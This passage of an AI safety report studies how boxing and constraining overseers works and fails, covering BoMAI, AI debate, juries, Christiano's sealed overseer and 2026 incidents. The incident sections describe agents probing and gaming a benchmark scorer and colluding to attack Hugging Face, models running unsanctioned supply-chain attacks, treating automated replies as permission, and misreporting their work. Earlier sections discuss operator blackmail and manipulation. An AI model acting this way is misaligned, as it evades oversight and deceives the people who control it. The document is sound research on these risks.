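When c is 0.9, the score is −0.11 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't, so the AI benefits from making the operator's beliefs more accurate, at least by its own estimate. The AI learns about past events from a log. It assumes its actions can't affect the log, so it has no incentive to tamper with it. This variant also needs the sealed room, because without it the AI would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

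### What the operator carries out with her

BoMAI gains nothing from what happens after the episode, but what it does to earn reward could still cause harm later. Wei Dai worried that it might talk the operator into a world view that made her generous with rewards. If she then spread those ideas outside, they could, in the worst case, permanently damage humanity's prospects. Cohen thought such an extreme side effect unlikely when the AI wasn't aiming for it. He also proposed adding a second operator who watches the first for signs of hypnosis and whose only power is to end the episode. Wei Dai replied that each time the designers block one kind of manipulation and try again, they risk a catastrophic one.

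Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than simple deception. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it has no reason to call the threat off. They answer that the AI can act outside only through the operator, knowingly or unknowingly, so she can defeat any threat by doing nothing when she leaves. But she would then have to discard any useful answer from that session, since it might be part of the threat.

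### Putting the judge and the debaters in one room

Debate between two AIs might help the operator recognise bad answers. But Cohen argues in his post *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020) that each debater has a reason to trick the judge into running code that takes over the world, replaces the judge and settles the debate in that debater's favour. He doesn't expect an opponent to be much protection. He compares the debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. Their shots may keep colliding, but if both keep trying, one of them will probably score.

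One precaution is to make the debaters care only about the next few replies. Cohen thinks an AI that cares only about the next reply is probably safe, but useless if it can print only one word at a time. Developers could gradually increase the number of replies it cares about until it starts to be useful, but it might become dangerous first, and the number at which it does might depend on the topic.

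He prefers to seal the judge in as well and end the debate when the judge leaves. "The classic AI Box is a box with a giant hole in it", he writes, because the person who reads the answers can carry the AI's influence outside. Wei Dai had already suggested boxing the judge and debaters together in 2019. Cohen replied that this would be close to BoMAI if it also had a human explorer (the earlier name for the mentor) and a measure to erase the operator's memory. He later dropped the memory measure. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues add that both debaters should lose if the door opens early. If only one lost, the other would have a reason to drive the judge out. The rule doesn't deter a debater that is already certain to lose, since driving the judge out wouldn't make its result any worse.

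The room doesn't stop the debaters from manipulating the judge inside it. Wei Dai imagined a losing debater warning the judge that reading any more from its opponent would let the opponent take over the judge's mind. The judge couldn't check the warning without reading more. Cohen suggested that the judge could stop reading and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning, but Wei Dai pointed out that a real manipulator would then win 75% of the time even after being caught. The alternative is to make the accuser expose the trick while the judge keeps reading. That works only if exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out, and neither Cohen nor Wei Dai had much evidence that it is.

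Replying to *The “AI Debate” Debate*, Christiano argued that if a laboratory's own AI could easily kill people to win a debate, somebody else's AI had probably already killed them for their money. He also thought debate would be safe only if its honest answers were about as capable as a malicious AI's. Cohen expected the leading one or two projects to be months ahead of everyone else, perhaps more than a year, which would give them time to use a boxed system carefully. He became less confident after Christiano disagreed, and suggested making separate plans for long and short leads. A laboratory with a short lead might not have time to take its questions into a sealed room one session at a time.

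## Human overseers under restriction

The operator in BoMAI's sealed room is imaginary, but courts have put people under similar restrictions for centuries. Jurors give verdicts with serious consequences under rules that limit what they see, what they can say and whom they can talk to. Psychologists have studied how jurors behave under those rules and, more recently, how people with few options behave when they oversee machines. Their work is relevant to this report's assumption so far that boxing an overseer doesn't change her motives.

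### The jury as a boxed overseer

A criminal trial in the United States limits jurors in all four ways that a company might limit its engineer. The judge decides which evidence they hear. They answer "guilty" or "not guilty" to each charge and normally give no reasons. They serve for only one case, so they have little chance to pursue a plan across many verdicts. They may not discuss the case with outsiders, and in a few heavily publicised trials the judge sequesters them in a hotel, away from news and visitors.

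These limits mainly stop bribes, threats and prejudicial information from reaching the jury. The court deals with motives separately, by questioning potential jurors before the trial and dismissing those who seem biased. Because the verdict must be unanimous, one bribed juror can prevent a verdict but can't produce one alone.

### Keeping evidence out and telling people to ignore it

Jurors sometimes hear evidence they shouldn't, such as a witness mentioning the defendant's earlier conviction, and the judge then tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of dozens of experiments on whether this instruction works. The basic comparison is between mock jurors who never hear the disputed evidence and mock jurors who hear it and are told to ignore it. If the instruction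 worked perfectly, both groups would reach the same verdicts.

Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and telling jurors to disregard it didn't reliably remove the effect. Jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. When a judge admitted evidence after an objection, the dispute drew attention to it and gave it more influence.

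If the company doesn't want the server agent's arguments to sway its engineer, it should therefore delete them before she reads the proposal. Telling her to ignore them would probably work less well. If she has already read them, explaining why she should ignore them, for instance because this agent's justifications have often been wrong, is likely to work better than just ordering her to. Real jurors may try harder to follow instructions than mock jurors, who know that their verdicts won't send anyone to prison, but trying harder may not be enough to forget something.

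### Verdicts that follow the jurors' own view of justice

Jurors still control the verdict, however little they see. In jury nullification, jurors acquit a defendant they believe the law requires them to convict, because they think the law is unjust or that applying it to this defendant would be. American courts can do little about it, because jurors don't have to explain a verdict and can't be punished for it, and the prosecution can't appeal against an acquittal. In the nineteenth century, some northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. In the twentieth, some all-white southern juries acquitted white men who had plainly killed Black people. Nothing in the procedure favoured the first use of this power over the second.

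A jury's power resembles an overseer's veto. Jurors can permanently block a conviction, but a judge can set aside a conviction that the evidence doesn't support, and jurors can't convict anyone of a charge that the prosecutor never brought. Jurors who put their own views first can still do great harm, mostly by acquitting people.

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges about more than 3,500 criminal cases and compared each jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given alone. Judge and jury agreed in a little over three quarters of cases. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

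Most of these disagreements weren't nullification. Judges often attributed them at least partly to the evidence, and Kalven and Zeisel concluded that jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant mattered mainly when the evidence was close. But the judges had not been in the jury room, so they had to guess at the jurors' reasons.

If overseers are similar, their biases will show mostly in close cases, where a bad verdict is easiest to defend. A company that tests its engineer by slipping in obviously dangerous proposals could easily miss her bias, because she might reject every one of them and still favour the server agent whenever the right answer was debatable.

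Irwin Horowitz tested whether jurors behave differently when they know they can follow their consciences. In *The Effect of Jury Nullification Instruction on Verdicts and Jury Functioning in Criminal Trials* (1985), he gave some mock juries ordinary instructions and told the rest about this power, some more explicitly than others. The most explicit instructions made juries more lenient in a euthanasia case and harsher in a drunk-driving case, and juries that received them spent less of their discussion on the evidence. In a later experiment, Horowitz found similar effects when the defence lawyer told jurors about the power, and weaker ones when the prosecutor challenged the argument.

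All of these juries had the same verdicts available and differed only in what they thought a verdict was for. Similarly, an engineer who has treated her scores as technical judgements might use them quite differently once somebody tells her that they also decide how much power the server agent gets, even though her box hasn't changed.

### A drone overseer with one button

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an overseer has only one option. In their online experiment, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone flying by itself. Towards the end of each video the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle. An alarm sounded, and ten seconds later six actions appeared on the screen: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven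 seconds to pick one.

All participants saw six actions, and one group could select any of them. For the other groups, an AI adviser greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one to select. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always selectable, so participants with only one selectable action could either choose it or let the drone crash.

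The one-action group saved the most drones and decided fastest. They also found the work less demanding than people with four or six actions did. But they felt less autonomous than every other group, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Task motivation didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

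| Selectable actions | Autonomy after round 1 | Autonomy after round 9 | Meaningfulness after round 1 | Meaningfulness after round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

The gap in autonomy grew mainly because people with a choice felt freer over time. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, and the one-action group's autonomy rating fell to 3.85, compared with 4.79 for people who had all six actions.

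The finding on autonomy is less striking than it looks, because one of the two statements used to measure it was that the available actions restricted the participant so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. People with a single button would almost have to agree. The finding on meaningfulness is more informative. The study measured motivation with a single statement about having fun, after about ten minutes of actual overseeing, so the result can't show whether someone would still want to do the job well after a year.

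Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. Participants learned after every round whether the drone had survived, so repeatedly saving it may have made them feel more in control. The association therefore doesn't show that feeling autonomous makes people better overseers.

The one-action group did well only because the adviser was never wrong in an emergency. If it had offered the right action in 80% of emergencies, the group could have saved at most 80% of the drones. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a less rigid method in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. A machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a preset probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without asking anybody. Otherwise a person chooses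 from the set, and on some tasks this restriction makes the joint decisions more accurate. With a preset probability of 95%, however, the right answer could be missing in up to one case in twenty, and a person limited to the set could not choose it.

Faas and colleagues expect one-button oversight to occur in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for high-risk uses of AI and employers may give those overseers little to decide. Such overseers would add little safety. According to Sterz and colleagues, people can reliably reduce a risk only if they can take an action that averts it, and an overseer with one button can do that only if the machine has already found the action.

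### Does a box leave motives alone?

A restriction can make rogue behaviour relatively more attractive, without changing anyone's motives, by making honest work less attractive. In the earlier example, requiring a second signature cut the expected value of the engineer's attempt to 15, below the 20 that honest work was worth to her. Suppose the new rules also make the job so tedious that it is worth only 10 to her. She then makes the attempt, because it is worth more to her than the job. The tedium lowers the tipping point from about 53% to 47%.

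She still cares about the same things in the same proportions, so the failure lies in option control itself. The company made her rogue option worse, but it made her best honest option worse by a larger amount. Resentment would change her motives. If she decides that an employer who treats her this way deserves to be deceived, she no longer assigns −10 to deception, and the tipping point falls further, to 40%.

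Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues in which restricted employees began to work around their restrictions. The employees were loan officers whose main task was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. They started manipulating the information so that they could influence the decisions again. They may have been trying to help deserving applicants, and a single case can't show how common such behaviour is. But it is what the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict, since the officers had lost their official say over loans and found a similar but unofficial way to influence them.

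Restrictions may also make an overseer less attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help daydreaming. Even with excellent intentions, that overseer may miss the month's only emergency.

A company may be able to avoid these effects while forbidding a great deal, as long as it leaves a real choice. In the drone experiment, people with two actions felt about as autonomous as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn that employers could abuse this finding by offering choices that make no practical difference. That might work for ten minutes, but an engineer who enters scores every day would probably notice that the scores have no effect.

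Nobody in the experiment had a reason or opportunity to sabotage anything, so its results don't show how much restrictions change the motives that matter most for safety. Work psychologists have generally found that people with more autonomy are more motivated and more satisfied, and Faas and colleagues expect effects on motivation to appear over longer periods. Treating motives as fixed is probably a fair simplification for a juror who serves for a week, but it is harder to defend for an employee who works under restrictions for years.

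### A person sealed inside a definition

In the most extreme proposal for boxing a human overseer, the overseer is hypothetical. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to write down a precise goal for a very powerful AI without first working out what people value. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying values through a process that would find them. To Christiano's knowledge, his was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it was an adequate solution. Some readers nicknamed the idea "Paul-boxing".

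The AI's goal is to make a number, U, as high as possible. To define U, the developers first collect detailed brain-imaging data from a volunteer. They then describe a brute-force search for a mathematical model that explains the data, so that the model should respond to any situation as the volunteer would. They also describe an idealised computer with unlimited memory and speed. U is the number the modelled person would eventually enter if she sat down at this computer with as much time as she wanted.

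The AI only has to reason about what the person would enter, so nobody has to run the search or build the computer. Similarly, a person can be confident that a friend would refuse a bribe without offering them one. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary he posted for discussion, Christiano describes this approach as leaving the philosophical work to someone "on a more relaxed schedule".

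The AI can try to raise U, even though a definition has already fixed its value, because the sealed person is free to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI, and to make her answer depend on what the AI does. She might enter 1 if it cures diseases and lets people run their own lives, and 0 if it hurts anyone. An AI that expects this has a reason to behave well. This makes the sealed person its overseer, and U her judgment of everything it ever does.

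Someone this well sealed is hard to consult. Christiano hoped that the AI would still avoid torture, for example, because people can already guess that the sealed person would disapprove, and an AI that reasons as well as people do should reach the same conclusion. A critic in the discussion replied with a variation on the definition in which the developers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which nobody can feasibly recover it. An unlimited search could still find the data, so the definition specifies the same U. People would still expect the volunteer to disapprove of torture, but an AI that had only the definition couldn't work this out.

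One answer was that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that the AI could ask anything useful while nobody knows how to define torture formally. Christiano later acknowledged a basic concern that an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition.

### Keeping the AI away from the sealed person

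Wei Dai worried that the AI could get the sealed person to enter something easy to achieve. The AI can't send her a message, because she exists only in a definition, but she may simulate the AI, and it can work out that she may. Its simulated double will make the same decisions it does, so it can choose its behaviour for the effect on her. Dai called this "acausal control", meaning influence through somebody's prediction or simulation of a decision, without physical contact. The simulated AI might threaten her, or argue so well that she never suspects manipulation.

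The reply was that the sealed process should take no input and answer blindly. One participant called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", because the box is meant to keep the AI out. The sealed person would also have to avoid running the AI in her own simulations. She would have to avoid running any other dangerous AI there anyway, so the participant didn't count this as an additional problem.

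With no input, however, she can't see what the AI does, so she can't score it. She has to write a general rule for judging all of the AI's future conduct, which she will never observe. The discussion also included doubts that anyone could write such a rule without observing the world it applies to.

Christiano's own version lets the sealed person do whatever she likes, including simulating the AI. On one interpretation, keeping the AI out is a precaution she could relax once she understood the dangers well enough, so she would be setting the limits of her own box.

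Even a perfect input limit wouldn't protect against motives the sealed person brought with her. Another objection was that people's real values may be partly selfish. If so, she could eventually realise this and direct the AI to serve her and the people she has simulated, at the expense of everyone outside. She could do this without being manipulated, just by entering a number.

### What long isolation might do to values

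Isolation might also change what the overseer wants. One commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and made to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure a particular man of cancer. The commenter said that after ten years he might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulated copy of him would feel the same.

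Christiano answered that unlimited computing power would make the box much more comfortable. The person could start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with, perhaps including copies of herself. But he said her values might shift in another way, because she would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical, and this might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

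Critics weren't convinced that comfort would help. A person with complete control over her surroundings might settle into a life of pleasure and put off the question forever. Small early decisions could have large, unpredictable effects on what she later became. If she created a community, she would have to keep everyone productive and prevent drift in their values and her own, which one commenter considered far too hard for one person.

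Stuart Armstrong argued more generally that the output of such a process can't simply be what "human values" means, because people outside can already describe ways the process might fail, such as unhealthy social pressures or an ideal environment that twists the people in it. If the output defined human values, it couldn't be wrong about them, and these worries would make no sense. One reply was that the people inside can anticipate these failures too. They could quarantine parts of their project and examine them from outside, so they should be able to avoid any danger a critic can foresee.

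Armstrong accepted that this answers almost any objection, which was partly why it bothered him. The people inside might think of a problem only after it had changed them. Including many different people would make it more likely that someone notices in time, but would also give harmful social dynamics more room. He preferred to work on questions about values now, while people understand the pressures they are under, and to leave technical problems to their later selves. Others thought it would be enough to give the people inside a core set of critical considerations from which they could work out the rest.

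No existing evidence from living people could decide the matter. Jurors are isolated for weeks or months at most, while the person Christiano describes may have thousands of years. Christiano later allowed Hugh only a few hours.

### Is it wrong to confine an overseer?

An engineer can resign if she dislikes her restrictions, and an operator can refuse to enter a sealed room. Jurors often have no choice about serving, but their restrictions end with the trial. An AI overseer may have none of these protections, so boxing it may wrong it if it has interests of its own.

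*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) develops the objection through the story of Emma, a digital emulation of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. She has the mental abilities of an ordinary adult. Her developers keep her in a secure facility, erase her memory so that she can't form subversive plans, watch her constantly, and deceive her into thinking she has escaped so they can see what she does. Several of these measures would also be useful for boxing an overseer. When Emma learns where she is, she says she would like to leave, but security measures stop her. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement wrongs Emma just as it wrongs innocent human prisoners, because she is innocent too.

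Emma's developers could reply that releasing her would be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reject a similar argument for destroying unsafe copies of her, because the developers created the danger and knew about it. But confining an innocent person sometimes seems justified, as in quarantine, at least if the danger is serious and those in charge keep the confinement short and comfortable. A box that lasts as long as the overseer is useful would be much harder to defend in this way.

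The objection applies only to overseers that merit moral consideration. For Bradley and Saad, a non-negligible probability that the system has moral interests is enough. But confinement may not harm every system that meets this standard. A model that only reads proposals and returns scores might have interests but no wish to go anywhere or talk to anyone.

Developers could also train an overseer to like its box. Unlike boxing alone, this would change the overseer's values. Bradley and Saad call systematic interference with an AI's beliefs and goals "brainwashing" and list it as a wrong in its own right. They also argue that an AI's consent is morally objectionable if it agrees to its treatment only because of earlier deception and brainwashing. A developer who wants to treat an AI overseer well may therefore have to choose between confining it against its wishes and changing those wishes.

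If the AI reasons about Christiano's sealed person only in general terms, nobody is actually confined. To make a very accurate prediction, however, the AI might simulate her in detail, and the simulated person might be conscious. The volunteer may have agreed to a brain scan, but it's doubtful that her agreement could bind a copy who wakes up in the box.

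## When an overseer stays within its task and when it stops

A company would have less need to confine an overseer who would keep to her job anyway. The engineer, or a model in her place, might score the server agent's proposals faithfully for years, but some of the reasons for doing so would disappear if the overseer became more capable.

### What lies outside an overseer's task

A task boundary separates what somebody has asked or authorised an agent to do from everything else it could do. For the server agent, the boundary mostly separates actions. The agent may propose ways to free disk space but may not copy customer records.

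A list of actions isn't enough to define an overseer's task, because a verdict is within the task only if it is the overseer's honest answer to the question the company asked. Suppose the engineer gives a plan a score of 85. She is doing her job if she thinks the plan deserves 85, but not if she thinks it deserves 40 and enters 85 because the plan will help her get the administrator's password later. The company's software receives the same number in both cases, so although the company can block a forbidden command, no limit on outputs can stop the dishonest 85 and still allow the honest one.

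### Three reasons for keeping to it

The engineer may stay within her task because nothing outside it would serve her better, because she hasn't noticed a better option, or because she has noticed one and rejected it as outside her task. This isn't a standard classification. All three cases produce the same scores on an ordinary working day, but they lead to different behaviour after an upgrade or a change in the box.

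Suppose an overseer doesn't care whether she stays within her task. She notices m options inside it and n outside it, and picks the one she likes best. If how much she likes an option doesn't depend on whether it is inside the task, every option is equally likely to be her favourite, so she stays within the task with probability m/(m + n). The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Options noticed inside the task | Options noticed outside it | Chance that she stays inside |
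|---|---|---|---|
| Tight box | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| No box, limited insight | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| No box, much more insight | 20 | 980 | 2% |

An overseer with more insight also notices better ways to do her job. But most of the new options she notices will be outside her task, because a task is a small part of what a capable agent could do. The formula is too pessimistic about an overseer whose employer rewards good work well, and too optimistic about one who wants power, since she can get more of it from options outside the task.

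Caring about the boundary can mean two things. The engineer may count crossing it as a disadvantage, like the dislike of deception in the earlier calculation. If she gives it a weight of 50, she stays inside until she finds an outside option that beats her best honest one by more than 50, and each new option is another chance to find one. Or she may refuse to consider any option she recognises as outside her task, in which case adding more of them makes no difference.

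Of the three reasons, then, only caring about the boundary can still keep an overseer within her task once she has far more options and insight, and it does so reliably only if no gain would persuade her to cross it. She also has to care about what the company meant, because an overseer who excludes only what her instructions literally forbid will find the nearest unblocked strategy, just as she would with a badly designed box. Greater capability makes an overseer who cares about that meaning safer, because she will understand better where the boundary is, but it makes one who doesn't care more dangerous.

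### Where the line is hard to draw

Instructions are often ambiguous. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked AI agents to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string from it. OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, reports that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't specify how they could use it. GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions, and AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed.

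An agent that cares about staying within its task would ask what an unclear instruction means, or would use the narrower reading until somebody answered. The engineer can do the same if she is told to score plans for "usefulness" but not whom they should be useful to. If her box only lets her output a whole number, she can't ask and has to guess. A tight limit on outputs can therefore cause a well-meaning overseer to go beyond its task.

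An agent may also be wrong about its situation. The AI company Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models took part in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Actions that would have been within the task in a simulation were outside it on a real system. Crossing a boundary by mistake is weak evidence of whether an agent cares about that boundary, but an agent that does care should become more cautious when it sees signs that its targets are real.

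Other tasks can't be done within their limits. The engineer may read a proposal carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is safe, because she isn't allowed to see the file that would settle the question. Her box needs an output that lets her say so. Ball and Gao's ban on middling scores would make the problem worse, because an overseer who has read the proposal and still doesn't know would have no honest score to give.

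The company may also judge the overseer by something outside her task. Suppose the engineer gets a bonus whenever a plan she scored highly turns out well. She can earn it by judging better, by secretly repairing bad plans after she approves them, or by influencing whoever measures the results. Only better judgement answers the company's question. But if developers train a model on the same bonus, they can't tell whether it has learned to answer the question or to earn the bonus, since both aims usually lead to the same scores.

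The hardest case is when an honest verdict would do harm. Suppose the company asks only whether a plan will free enough space by Friday. The engineer sees that it will, but that it will also delete records a hospital needs. If the engineer says "yes", the plan goes ahead. Falsely saying "no" would protect the hospital but overstep the engineer's task, much as a jury oversteps its own when it acquits against the law. The company can't tell whether an overseer who lies has a good reason or a bad one.

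She could decline to answer and say why. This is honest, and it prevents the harm as long as the software treats a missing answer as a refusal. A hostile overseer could use the same option to stall good plans, but that gives her only a veto, the least dangerous power an overseer can have. Without the option to decline, an overseer who keeps strictly to her task is predictable but will sometimes knowingly take part in harm.

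### The "X-and-only-X" problem

It is easier to check that an overseer has done her job than to check that she has done nothing else. In his critique on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky calls the general form of this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can test whether an AI's output has some property X, but they want an output that the AI optimised for X and nothing else. His example is an AI that writes programs to solve Rubik's Cubes. Developers can run each program, count its moves, and use the count to train the AI to write better programs. But a program might also make the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals, which counting moves won't reveal.

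Yudkowsky thinks this gives careless developers an advantage. A team willing to get X unsafely can build the test into its training and start at once, while a team that wants X and only X has no comparable test and must solve new problems first. He finds it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful team's work.

For the engineer, X might be that her scores are within three points of a second reviewer's. She can choose among seven scores for each proposal and still pass the check, which gives her about 2.8 bits of freedom per review and about 140 bits over fifty reviews. Most of this freedom is useless to her, but when two plans are nearly tied, or a plan is close to the threshold of 70, she can decide what happens to the servers by shifting a score by up to three points.

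Christiano accepted that the problem is real but described its origin differently. In his view, training on X optimises the agent only for X, but could produce an agent that pursues another goal, Y. The agent's actions would then serve both goals.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, because an AI that exactly copied a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden extra ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from those of the old master Shuusaku than to build one that beat him. He therefore expected that developers would need an already dangerously powerful AI to copy people this exactly. A copy known to differ from Christiano only in being slightly less intelligent would still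 be fairly reassuring, but one that merely passes for human would offer no protection against anything people can't detect. This is why, Yudkowsky argued, human inspection can't make a superintelligence's outputs safe.

Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either, and hoped to solve the problem in two other ways. In informed oversight, a smarter agent checks a weaker one and has some access to how it thinks, for instance through a system that shares part of the weaker agent's network and explains its decisions. The overseer could then recognise that an action serves Y even when it looks innocent. He also wanted worst-case techniques that would find the situations where an agent is most likely to behave badly, or show from a proof or its internal workings that it won't. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He said that if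 someone convinced him that one of them was impossible, he would largely conclude that he was "doomed".

Informed oversight conflicts with limits on an overseer's inputs, because it gives the overseer more to see. It also leaves open who checks the overseer. By the same logic, that would take someone smarter who can follow the overseer's reasoning, and checking that person would take someone smarter still. Christiano hoped that amplification would supply the smarter agent at each step. If the overseer is a human engineer, nobody can share part of a network with her, so the company has to rely on what she writes and does.

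### Agents that knew they were out of scope

Several incidents and tests in 2026 show how AI agents treat the boundaries of a difficult task. These agents were not overseeing anyone, so the evidence applies to overseers only indirectly.

The most thoroughly documented incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents exploit software weaknesses. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,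 and the third was under contract to it.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand the benchmark's automated scorer. Some tasks had by mistake been made impossible to complete as specified, and agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They thought the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and hoped to learn more about it from Hugging Face. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

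According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active in the group, over 90% quickly took part. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. It knew it had much the same opportunity as the others, so its refusal is the best sign in the episode that an agent cared about staying within bounds.

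Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group, which a simple desire for a high score doesn't fully explain. Other agents recruited them for this, sometimes by arguing that an agent that had already spoiled its chances had nothing left to lose, a state Carlsmith would call low failure aversion.

OpenAI defined the inquiry's scope and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They couldn't run the main model, and they left much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. Their account of the motive depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show everything that drove the agents.

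The scorer in this incident had the overseer's role, and the agents tried hard to learn how it worked and how to get round it. Capable agents are likely to do the same with any overseer whose approval they need to succeed.

### Two tests with opposite results

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. AISI ran a different test on some of the same models, described in its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The agents were supposed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and AISI counted how often they carried out supply-chain attacks, in which they attacked software outside the evaluation to reach others who rely on that software. The figures for AISI's test come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not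 to* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-6 Astra respects boundaries much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test, but much worse in AISI's. OpenAI describes the model as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be right for the kinds of situation they tested. OpenAI modelled its test on a failure it already knew about, and developers can train against known failures. A model that has learned to avoid only that kind of failure may not respect boundaries in new cases. OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures in a test doesn't establish reliability.

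AISI tested the model before its release and switched off the cyber classifiers, safeguards designed to block such activity. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the agents attacked nothing real. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing in a real environment.

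The figures also don't separate willingness from ability. AISI's rates count only completed attacks, and GPT-5.5 completed none. An older model might have a low rate because it respects the boundary, doesn't come up with the attack, or tries it and fails.

Clearer instructions helped only partly. AISI revised them to limit the test to named parts of the local environment, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security doesn't explain this behaviour, but the model seems to have been trying to get permission on record more than to learn what the testers wanted. An overseer with that habit might ask the company an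 unclear question and treat any reply as consent.

An earlier AISI test gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. The news site The Decoder reports that all five broke the rules in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, so ambiguity can't fully explain the violations.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authorised task without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give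 up on difficult work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. This is consistent with the Hugging Face incident, where agents persisted with tasks they should have reported as impossible.

Inaccurate reports are more worrying in an overseer than in an agent, because an overseer produces only reports. The problem may be hard to train away. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the models the company published in November had mostly similar alignment results to GPT-6 Astra but more often left known obstacles out of their reports.

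### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

Most of the direct evidence on AI overseers comes from language models that grade text. A judge that favors its own writing or protects other models has departed from the task the company gave it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models or people. The models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without special training. When the researchers trained two weaker models to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in line with their ability to recognise them, which suggests that recognition helps cause the bias.

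Another possible explanation is that models prefer familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models give higher marks than people do to text the models find predictable, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. A judge may also prefer its own work because that work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked, and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Strong models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong, they were more biased towards their own answers. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias towards wrong answers.

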